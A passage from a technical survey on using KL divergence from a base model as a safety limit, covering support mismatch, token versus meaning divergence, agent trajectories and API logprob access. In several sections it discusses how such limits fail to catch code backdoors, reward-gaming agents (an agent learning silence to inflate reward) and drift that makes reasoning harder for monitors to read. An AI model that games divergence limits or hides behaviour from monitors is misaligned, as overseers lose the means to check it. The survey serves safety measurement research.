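The cap makes an upper bound possible without assuming anything about unseen outputs. With λ = 1/2, every log ratio is at most 0.69, and replacing all values below −3 with −3 can only raise the average. With 10,000 samples from Q, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.056 nats at 99 percent confidence. But a bounded divergence is insensitive to rare new behaviour. If one output in a thousand is one the base never produces, and the process otherwise matches the base, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

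The remaining option is to report the share s of outputs outside the base's support, together with the divergence of the other outputs from P. In the token example, these are 20 percent and zero nats. The share is easy to certify, because if none of 10,000 sampled outputs is outside the support, s is below 0.05 percent with 99 percent confidence. The probability of a bad event is at most s plus the highest probability that the divergence limit allows for that event among the other outputs.

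This report doesn't show what the outputs outside the base distribution's support are, so an odd word counts as much as a backdoor. If nearly all long texts contain a discarded token, the divergence describes only the few that don't, and the share of tokens outside the kept set is more informative.

For a safety limit, the best default is probably to report separately the share of outputs that are impossible under the base, because this avoids assigning them an arbitrary penalty. If the base's truncation is only a quality setting, comparing with the untruncated base avoids the infinite divergence. If the base excludes some outputs for safety, the infinite value is correct and should be reported.

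### Truncated sampling in reinforcement learning

Support mismatch also arises in training when the serving engine samples from a truncated distribution but the training engine scores tokens under the untruncated model. Importance ratios don't correct this, because the ratio of untruncated to truncated probability at each step is α, the total probability of the kept tokens, for every kept token. Reweighting therefore scales each step but can't recover tokens that the sampler never draws.

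Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of treating answers that ran over the length limit. With truncated sampling, the two treatments pushed the entropy (spread) of the model's next-token probabilities in opposite directions. Using exact ratios left 98 percent of this difference, while rescaling the training engine's probabilities over the tokens the sampler kept removed it. On a 9-billion-parameter model, ten steps of uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 75.3 percent, while training with rescaling raised it to 84.2 percent.

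They also surveyed public reports and training recipes. Of the 105 in their main count, 50, including most reports on large models, did not disclose the sampler used in training. Of the 55 that did, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature, two corrected for truncation, and seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch. According to the survey, DeepSeek-V3.2 is among the systems that record the sampler's mask and apply it again in training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same fix but instead turns truncation off, which is simpler.

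These choices affect any divergence a training system logs. The serving engine vLLM returns logprobs from before truncation by default, so an evaluator who uses them for log q(x) misses log(1/α) at every step. For the 2-billion-parameter model above, the estimated divergence from its untruncated version would be zero instead of about 20 nats. Applying the sampler's mask to both the trained model and the base also omits the log of one over the base's probability for the kept set. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a grammar-masked model with a KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained model. If that reference has no mask, the penalty can't fall below log(1/P(valid)).

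*INTELLECT-3* (2025) drops a whole text from training if the ratio for any token falls below 0.00001. This protects the gradient from a few badly mismatched tokens, but an evaluator who did the same would discard the texts with the largest log ratios.

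## Should divergence be measured on tokens or on meanings?

Suppose the base outputs yes or no with equal probability and words each answer in one of eight equally likely ways. The process also outputs yes half the time, but always uses the same wording for each answer. The base gives each of its 16 texts a probability of 1/16, and the process gives two of them 1/2 each. Every text from the process has a log ratio of log 8, so the divergence between the distributions over texts is about 2.08 nats. The divergence between the distributions over answers is zero.

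The chain rule separates wording from meaning. Let c be the meaning that some fixed rule assigns to text x. Then

KL(texts) = KL(meanings) + E( KL( q(x | c) || p(x | c) ) ), with c drawn from Q.

The last term is the divergence in wording, which accounts for all 2.08 nats here. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between meanings is never larger than the divergence between texts, however the texts are grouped by meaning. A small token divergence therefore guarantees a small divergence between meanings. A large token divergence is harder to interpret because it may reflect only style.

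A small divergence between meanings does not guarantee a small divergence between texts. Suppose a coding assistant puts backdoors into half of its programs, the base model does so in one in a thousand, and every program from both passes its tests. If we group programs by test result, the divergence is zero, but the texts diverge by at least 2.76 nats.

One advantage of coarse groups is that samples alone can sometimes certify an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose we draw 10,000 answers from each distribution, and exactly half of the answers in each sample are yes. By Hoeffding's inequality, both true shares are within 1.73 percentage points of one half with 99 percent confidence, so the divergence between the answers is at most 0.0024 nats. This works because yes and no are both common under the base. If the process produces a meaning that never appears in the base sample, the bound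 is infinite.

### Several token sequences for one text

A smaller ambiguity, separate from meaning, is that a model can usually produce the same text through several token sequences, although the tokenizer splits it in only one standard way. For example, "unsafe" might be one token, or "un" followed by "safe". If the model gives these sequences probabilities of 0.010 and 0.002, the text has probability 0.012, and scoring only the standard sequence makes its logprob 0.18 nats too low. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for using the sum. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

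The difference is usually small. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum over tokenizations by importance sampling and found that it changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5 percent in most cases, and by more for long, complex words. That can still matter for a divergence limit. If a long text has a logprob of −2,000 nats, 0.5 percent is 10 nats. Much of this error may cancel when we subtract one model's logprob from the other's, but this isn't guaranteed.

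The simplest approach is to record the tokens the process produced and score them under both models. The resulting token divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between texts, but the bound can be loose. If the process always writes "unsafe" as one token and the base always writes it as two, the token divergence is infinite even though the text is the same. If the models have different tokenizers, the comparison has to use texts.

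### Grouping answers by entailment

The best-known way to group texts by meaning comes from work on detecting false answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and ask a language model whether each answer entails another, given the question. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The researchers add up the answers' probabilities within each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1 and compute the entropy. A variant that uses the number of answers in each group instead of their probabilities performs about as well.

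High semantic entropy indicates that the model's answers disagree in meaning, so Farquhar and colleagues used it to predict errors. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences.

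Semantic entropy describes a single distribution, so it can't replace a divergence. A process Q that always answers yes and a base P that always answers no both have zero semantic entropy, but KL(Q||P) is infinite. To estimate a divergence, an evaluator can pool the answers from both distributions, group them by meaning, and compare each group's share under Q with its share under P.

Counts are also safer than the probabilities in the standard method. Farquhar and colleagues average a text's token logprobs instead of adding them, so that long answers don't dominate, but the result is no longer the probability of the text. An earlier version, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), gave equal weight to every group it found. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that this is correct only if the groups are random draws from the distribution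 over meanings, and instead weights each group by its estimated probability. For two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, but equal weighting gives 1.20.

The grouping itself can go wrong in both directions. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the method treated these as different meanings. If a base gave the full date half the time and a process always did, this grouping would report 0.69 nats with no change in the facts. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured such errors on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers:

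| Pair of answers | Method | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Key fact changed, otherwise the same | General text embeddings | 0.91 |
| Contradictory, with the same ending | Language model's internal states | 0.87 |
| Both correct, very different lengths | Entailment model | 0.29 |
| Full correct sentence and bare correct answer | Entailment model | 0.27 |

The embeddings would merge contradictory answers, and the entailment model would separate equivalent ones. Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder on sampled answers that a language model had marked as correct or incorrect. They treated two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this encoder in existing methods improved 120 of 126 results, and the best combination reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. But the training labels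 don't cover pairs of incorrect answers, so the encoder isn't trained to detect when a process replaces a harmless error with a dangerous one.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several clustering methods with a human rater's groupings. Entailment and embedding methods both agreed with the rater on roughly 80 to 90 percent of pairs. This agreement is good enough to rank answers by uncertainty, but errors at this rate could easily hide a harm that affects one output in a thousand. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids pairwise entailment checks by clustering embeddings instead, but it depends on the embeddings capturing the facts that matter.

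Long texts are harder still, because two passages can agree on some claims and not on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into factual claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This measures uncertainty about individual claims, but not which claims the model includes. A process that leaves out every warning could keep the same distribution of answers to each question.

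### Quantized embeddings

For open-ended text, evaluators often use MAUVE, a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to compare machine text with human text. A base model's outputs could take the place of the human text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert about 5,000 texts from each source to vectors with a language model.
2. Sort all the vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points.
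3. Count how often each source falls into each cluster.
4. Compute the KL divergence of each source's cluster distribution from mixtures of the two, and combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the cluster distributions are identical.

Pillutla and colleagues compared eight combinations of GPT-2 model size and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.952 with human judgements of which texts seemed more human, compared with 0.810 for a common alternative based on perplexity. The rankings barely changed when the number of clusters varied between 100 and 5,000.

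*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) showed that MAUVE's agreement with human judgements does not come from approximating the divergence between texts. MAUVE ignores all differences within clusters, and cluster probabilities even correlated negatively with the probabilities that the models gave their own texts. Yet every divergence tested matched human judgements better when computed on clusters, and KL(Q||P) did slightly better than MAUVE's own formula.

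Pimentel and colleagues then altered human texts to see which changes affected the cluster-based scores. Shuffling the words or removing all common function words had a large effect, but removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. The scores rated human text without articles as closer to ordinary human text than the output of the largest GPT-2 model. Clusters fitted to general web text also predicted a text's sentiment with reasonable accuracy, but not its topic or author. A process could therefore change its subject matter a lot with little effect on the score. Pimentel and colleagues warn that such measures can be gamed.

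Later work found that scores also depend heavily on the setup:

- According to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), every generator tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew.
- *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) found that two GPT-2 models ranked sixth and seventh on texts of up to 384 tokens, but fourth and fifth on texts of 512 and 1,024.
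- *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that weaker embedding models can inflate the score, and that several common ones read only the first 75 to 256 tokens.

These results are compatible with the robustness that Pillutla and colleagues found, which was for rankings of a few GPT-2 settings with 5,000 samples each. But the results rule out a fixed safety threshold on the score unless the whole setup is fixed too. Estimating the divergence between clusters adds further error. With 5,000 samples from each of two identical distributions over 500 equally likely clusters, the estimated KL divergence averages about 0.1 nats. The estimate can therefore exceed the text divergence, even though the true cluster divergence cannot.

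Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that MAUVE misses random tokens at the start of a text because it usually represents the text by the model's internal state at the last token. Their alternative uses the internal state at every token and compares the resulting clouds of points with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This method detected the random tokens and agreed with human rankings better than MAUVE did.

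Na, Na and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to training in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. If the base model would output "cat", KL divergence treats switches to "kitten" and "table" alike, whereas a Wasserstein distance can count the first switch as smaller. Penalising this distance from the reference model gave better responses than penalising KL. A Wasserstein safety limit, though, depends on the distances chosen between tokens or texts. If a harmless text and a harmful one are only 0.1 apart, a process can move all the base's probability from the first to the second and stay within 0.1 of the base. A Wasserstein limit therefore doesn't bound the probability of a bad event the way a KL limit does.

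### Outcome classes for programs and plans

We can group programs and plans by what they do. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) notes that language models split probability among many programs that behave identically. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs the generated programs on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs.

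Grouping programs by behaviour works much better than grouping them by entailment. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that entailment models put all the sampled programs into one group for more than 80 percent of Python and SQL prompts. The entropy was then zero whether or not the code was correct, and a divergence computed on these groups would also be zero. Grouping by behaviour separated the programs, but the groups depend on the test inputs. If a backdoor responds to one input in a million, 100 random tests will miss it 99.99 percent of the time.

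The order of actions in a plan raises a similar issue. A plan with six independent steps can be written in 720 orders. If the base picks an order at random and the process always uses the same one, the process diverges from the base by log 720, or 6.58 nats, even though both do the same things. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) describes a planning problem in which an equivalence relation lets the planner skip plans equivalent to those it has found. One such relation groups plans that contain the same actions the same number of times. But backing up a database before an upgrade is safer than doing so afterwards, even though both plans end with an upgraded database and a backup. A grouping for safety purposes should therefore record risky intermediate states as well as the final outcome.

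Evaluators should also fix the groups before seeing the process's outputs. Otherwise a developer could merge whichever groups show a difference. Token divergence is the better measure when it is low enough to meet the limit, because no one has to list the relevant outcomes in advance.

### Drift from a base model

Token divergence is a poor indicator of importance, as recent comparisons of models with their fine-tuned versions show. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the differences between two models' responses to 1,000 user prompts, clustered the descriptions and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The method found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts, but it identified the right model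 in all of those cases. Searching for the tokens with the largest KL divergence mainly found formatting differences.

A change in formatting can produce a larger divergence than a rise in harmful advice. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, a divergence of 0.29 nats. If harmful advice rose from one response in 10,000 to 3.4 percent, the divergence would be 0.16 nats. Comparing meanings, however, can detect only differences that appear in the outputs. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was female, and neither of their two main methods detected this, because the assumption hardly ever showed in responses to the test prompts.

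A given amount of change in tokens also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of change in meaning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined a model after reinforcement learning on mathematics and found common function words among the tokens at high-divergence positions, while numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence positions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that diversity of meaning was nearly three times as sensitive to token-level entropy in fine-tuned models as in their base models.

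*SAHOO* (2026) measures lexical and semantic drift separately in systems that improve themselves. Lexical drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies. Semantic drift is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a baseline response and the current one. The semantic measure compares two individual responses, so two random answers from an unchanged model can show drift. It can also miss real changes. Hoche and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.91 for answers with a changed key fact, which would give a semantic drift of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1.

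Wording can matter for safety even when the answer stays the same, because people monitor AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. The two methods made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

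Sullivan and Koller also prove that rewarding only the answer permits unlimited drift from human language, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest achievable reward. They measure drift as KL(human||model), which becomes infinite if the model stops writing something that humans would write. The second result does not hold for KL(Q||P) with human language as P. Suppose human-like text reaches the best answer 1 percent of the time. Keeping only those texts gives the highest reward at a divergence of log 100, or 4.61 nats, and their reasoning is still human-like. The theorem therefore doesn't show that high reward requires illegible reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift it describes can come entirely from changes in the answers.

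## How is divergence measured for an agent acting in a random environment?

An agent, such as a language model that runs commands on a computer, alternates between acting and observing the result. Usually nobody can compute the probability of what it observes, such as a web page or a patient's blood sugar, but these unknown probabilities often cancel out of the divergence.

Let h_t be the history before step t, meaning all earlier actions and observations. The agent takes action a_t with probability q(a_t | h_t), and the environment returns observation o_t with probability e(o_t | h_t, a_t). The whole trajectory has probability

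q(trajectory) = Π q(a_t | h_t) · e(o_t | h_t, a_t), multiplied over steps.

For the base agent, p(a_t | h_t) replaces q(a_t | h_t), but the factors e are the same if both agents act in the same environment. They drop out of the density ratio, so by the chain rule

KL(Q||P) = Σ E( KL( q(· | h_t) || p(· | h_t) ) ), summed over steps, with the histories drawn from Q.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this identity to define the divergence between an agent and its teacher. If an agent takes 20 steps and its actions diverge from the base by 0.05 nats at each step, the trajectories diverge by 1 nat, however random the environment is.

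The histories must be sampled from Q. If an agent misuses a password that the base never obtains, a comparison on the base's histories will miss the misuse. The environment's responses must also depend only on the recorded history. If a website recognises one of the agents and responds to it differently, the probabilities of its responses no longer cancel.

Language models assign probabilities to every token in a transcript, including the environment's, so scoring the whole transcript can misstate how far the agent's behaviour has diverged. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting tool output, such as error messages, by 0.1 nats per token. A transcript with 5,000 tokens of tool output would then add 500 nats unrelated to the agent's behaviour. *A²TGPO* (2026), a training method for agents, leaves such tokens out of its loss. *TeamTR* (2026), which monitors divergence in teams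 of agents, counts only the tokens that the active agent wrote.

### Selected luck

The cancellation fails if someone selects runs after seeing how they turned out. Suppose the base chooses between a careful action and a gamble with equal probability. The careful action succeeds half the time and the gamble one time in ten, so 30 percent of runs succeed. If we keep only the successful runs, their divergence from the base is log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats. The careful action accounts for 5/6 of them, and the chain rule splits the total:

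| Part | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5/6 log( (5/6)/(1/2) ) + 1/6 log( (1/6)/(1/2) ) | 0.243 |
| Environment | 5/6 log(1/0.5) + 1/6 log(1/0.1) | 0.961 |
| Total | log(1/0.3) | 1.204 |

About 80 percent of the divergence comes from luck in the environment. An agent that copied the actions in the selected runs would diverge from the base by only 0.243 nats and would succeed 43 percent of the time, whereas the selected runs all succeed. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes this problem in methods that train agents to imitate high-scoring runs. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards, and these methods fail even with unlimited data.

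The same issue arises in control as inference, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) supposes that each step succeeds with probability e^r, where r is a reward of at most zero, and infers what the agent probably did given that every step succeeded. In a random environment, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the actions, so the resulting agent behaves as if it could influence random outcomes.

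Suppose a safe action has a reward of −2, and a gamble has a reward of 0 or −100 with equal probability. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on success makes the agent gamble 79 percent of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is −50. Levine fixes this by holding the environment's probabilities constant and letting only the actions change. The best policy then maximises expected reward minus the divergence of its actions from the base, and it almost never gambles. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the usual KL penalty for language models from the same framework. The problem doesn't arise when a model only writes text, because there are no environment probabilities to change.

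### Planning with an inaccurate world model

Divergence measured in a simulation may be wrong even when the agent's action probabilities are correct, because the simulation may produce histories at different rates than the real environment does. Suppose an agent matches the base distribution except after a server warning, when its actions diverge by 5 nats. If the warning appears in one simulated run in 1,000 but one real run in ten, the divergence is 0.005 nats in the simulation and 0.5 nats in the real environment.

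*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) bounds how much worse a world model's predictions can get under a new policy. Let η be the KL divergence of the model's predicted trajectories from the correct ones under the policy that collected the training data. Let κ be the largest factor by which the new policy increases the probability of any history-action pair. The model's divergence under the new policy is at most κη. Suwandi uses an ideal Bayesian predictor as the correct distribution, but the argument also works for the real environment.

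This also bounds the error in a simulated divergence. If an agent's action divergences add up to at most M nats in every run, the simulated and real averages of that sum differ by at most M √(κη/2), by Pinsker's inequality. With M = 5, κ = 100 and η = 0.0002, the bound is 0.5 nats.

The weak point is κ, which is infinite if the new policy reaches any situation that the training data never covered. Planners tend to steer toward such situations, because a model's predictions can be too optimistic there. If the training data came from the base, a cap on every density ratio also caps κ, but a KL limit does not. Suwandi also gives a bound for infinite κ, which adds the probability of entering a poorly covered branch. A model that is accurate on average can still be poor after a rare history. For example, if a history has probability 0.001, an average error of 0.001 nats allows an error of 1 nat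 after it.

The best-of-N bound holds at each step even with a bad world model, if the planner replans after every action. Suppose it simulates 16 independent runs of the base from the real current history, picks one and carries out only its first action. The 16 first actions are all draws from the base, so the divergence at each step is at most 1.84 nats. The bound no longer holds if the planner carries out the whole simulated plan without observing the real environment along the way. For example, suppose the base always stops at red lights and the simulated light was green. If the real light is red, the agent drives through it, which the base never does, so the divergence is infinite.

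### Reasoning before acting

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. If z is the reasoning text, the probability of an action is

q(a | h) = Σ q(z | h) · q(a | h, z), summed over all possible reasoning texts,

which is intractable. The simplest solution is to treat the reasoning as part of the action. By the data-processing inequality, the result is an upper bound on the divergence between actions, but it can be very loose. If the reasoning before each command is 1,000 tokens long and diverges by 0.02 nats per token, it adds 20 nats per step, even if the agent issues exactly the commands the base would have issued.

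A tighter bound, similar to AIDE, requires more sampling. For the base, we draw several reasoning texts from the same history, average the probability of the action after each, and take the log. For the process, we do the same but include the reasoning the agent wrote. The base's estimated log probability is then too low on average and the process's is too high, so the process's estimate minus the base's is an upper bound in expectation. The bound will still be loose if most of the reasoning sampled from the base gives the action almost no probability.

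### Staying close to an imitator

Another problem arises when the base is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to such a model while doing things those people would never do. Training makes KL(human||imitator) small, but the imitator can still give some probability to actions the human never takes. If the imitator takes such an action once in 22,000 runs, an agent that takes it every time diverges from the imitator by only 10 nats, although its divergence from the human is infinite.

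The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, which averages over all computable hypotheses about the human and gives longer ones less weight. One hypothesis is that the human acts normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Until the event happens, this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the human always acts normally fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't rule it out. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, an agent can switch to maximising reward after the event with a divergence from the imitator of about 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long it acts afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

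Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's architecture limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, after which silence was the likely continuation under Mixtral. Another language model judged unmodified Mixtral better than the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

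Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealised imitator is unrealistic and that their experiment did not test whether near-optimal policies are simple. The experiment does show that 20 nats of divergence can be enough for a lasting change in behaviour. A forum post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, raises a similar worry that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans.

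A commenter on the forum version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* replied that such strange conversations would probably also look strange in a high-level summary. This suggests adding a much tighter limit on the divergence between summaries. The summaries would omit most harmless changes in wording but still show that the teacher never spoke.

Cohen and colleagues prefer a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the human gives it, and asks for help with whatever probability remains. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the human does, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the human. Nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit. Their agent maximises reward but hands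 control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. This agent is also idealised, and its safety depends on the mentor's safety.

### Per step, per run or worst history

Small changes in action add up over a long run. Suppose an agent that controls insulin gives doses averaging 0.1 standard deviations below the base's. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose, but it reaches 5 nats over 1,000 doses, by which time total insulin is 3.2 standard deviations below normal.

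In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that an agent in a simulator of diabetes patients, whose reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, chose doses close to the base's, yet glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They compared penalizing the divergence between actions with penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. At the best strength of each KL penalty, the true reward was −73,400 with the action penalty and −48,900 with the occupancy penalty, compared with −72,600 for the base. By the data-processing inequality, a limit on the total action divergence also limits the occupancy divergence. But the action divergence includes harmless changes in action too, so a limit strict enough to be safe may prevent most improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate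 the occupancy divergence with a classifier, which doesn't provide an upper bound.

In language-model agents, the total can be very large. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Counting reasoning as well as actions, the log ratio reached about 228 nats over the trained agent's successful runs. Yet its individual actions looked ordinary under the base, with an average logprob of −12.2, compared with −10.3 for the base's own actions.

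However, the actions may diverge a lot even if their logprobs are similar. The average of −log p(a | h) is the divergence plus the entropy of the agent's own choices, so an agent that always issues the same command could diverge by the full 12.2 nats. The 228 figure is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues report an average log ratio of 26 on the base's own successful runs. For runs sampled from P, that average can't exceed log(1/success rate), which is 2.3 nats if one run in ten succeeds. The sampling settings therefore probably differed from those used for scoring.

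Evaluators can summarise an agent's divergence in several ways. Here are three agents that each take 100 steps:

| Agent | Average per step (nats) | Average per run (nats) | Worst history (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverges by 0.05 nats at every step | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Diverges by 5 nats at one step of every run | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Diverges by 10 nats, but only after a warning that appears in one run in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |

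The per-step average is the least useful measure for a safety limit, because an agent can lower it by taking more steps. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty replies became no rarer with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A per-step cap has a similar weakness, because the total it allows grows with the number of steps.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) discards training runs whose average divergence per step is too high, using only the probabilities of the actions the agent took. This average is a lower bound on the average computed over all possible actions, so a run that passes may still exceed the threshold. For example, if the agent takes an action that has probability 0.5 under both policies, the measured divergence at that step is zero, even if the other half of the probability has moved from a harmless action to a harmful one.

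In their theory, Cohen and colleagues define divergence as the worst-history value, which is the maximum over everything the agent might observe. This value doesn't depend on how often the environment produces a warning, but sampling can't establish it, because a sample can miss rare warnings. A developer can instead cap it by giving the agent a fixed budget for each run, as in the teacher experiment. The per-run average is probably the best figure to report, together with the number of steps and any enforced cap. If an agent keeps its memory between runs, the total should cover its whole lifetime, because the agent can spread a plan over many runs that each look close to the base.

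## What can be measured through a restricted API?

An outside evaluator usually accesses a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns text. Some APIs also return logprobs for a few of the most likely tokens. These partial logprobs give a lower bound on the divergence, but an upper bound requires information that the API doesn't supply. Detecting whether the model has changed at all takes far fewer resources, and sometimes the text alone is enough.

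### What the providers return

OpenAI's API can return logprobs, but not for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns the logprobs of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Another setting, logit bias, adds a number between −100 and 100 to any token's score before sampling. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out logprobs and temperature whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return logprobs.

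An API's actual behaviour can differ from its documentation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5.2 and two later models returned the sampled token's logprob but gave a server error if the user requested two or more top tokens. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 top tokens.

Anthropic offers a version of its API that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this version ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1 and any top-p threshold other than 0.99.

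Google added logprobs to its Gemini API in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but later withdrew them. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* still listed the settings in March 2026. A user who asked about two newer models on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, was told that models in the 3.X series no longer return logprobs, by design.

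Companies that host other developers' models often give more access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints they could reach (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), 164 returned logprobs, for 5 to 20 tokens.

### Bounds from partial logprobs

Suppose the API lists the same two tokens for both models, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 under Q and 0.5 and 0.3 under P. The unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.1 under Q and 0.2 under P. If we pool them into one category, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the result is no higher than the true divergence for that token:

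KL(Q||P) ≥ 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.085 nats.

The two lists may contain different tokens. Suppose Q's list is A (0.7) and C (0.2), and P's is A (0.5) and B (0.3). Pooling every token except A gives a lower bound of 0.082 nats. But P's unlisted tokens, which include C, have a total probability of 0.2, so C's probability under P is at most 0.2. The lowest divergence consistent with both lists is therefore 0.126 nats.

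An upper bound is harder because it requires a minimum probability under P for the unlisted tokens. Without one, the divergence has no finite bound, since Q might put its whole unlisted 0.1 on a single token that P almost never produces. If P gives every unlisted token a probability of at least m, these tokens contribute at most 0.1 log(0.1/m). In the first example, the total divergence is then at most 1.31 nats if m is one in a million, and 2.00 nats if m is one in a billion.

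The API doesn't reveal the floor on token probabilities. A provider could guarantee one by sampling each token uniformly from the whole vocabulary with probability 0.1 percent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token would then have a probability of at least 10^(−8). But if the base uses top-p truncation, as the Claude models above do by default, some tokens have probability zero and the upper bound is infinite.

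Even a known floor gives a loose bound for long texts. If Q gives the unlisted tokens 1 percent of the probability at every step and the floor is 10^(−9), those tokens could contribute up to 0.16 nats to the divergence at each step, or 322 nats over 2,000 steps.

The chain rule lets us add up the lower bounds for each token of a text, but this requires P's logprobs after every prefix that Q wrote. OpenAI's chat interface returns logprobs only for tokens the model generates, so the evaluator would have to make P continue a partly written answer. Not every API allows this. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list it among the requests that can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. The evaluator can instead compare only the first token of each answer over many prompts. This still gives a lower bound on the divergence between whole texts, but it misses any differences in later tokens.

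The API may also sample from a different distribution than the one its returned logprobs describe. Chauvin and colleagues define these logprobs as the log probabilities at temperature 1, so the values don't show the effect of any other temperature.

### How hidden probabilities could be recovered

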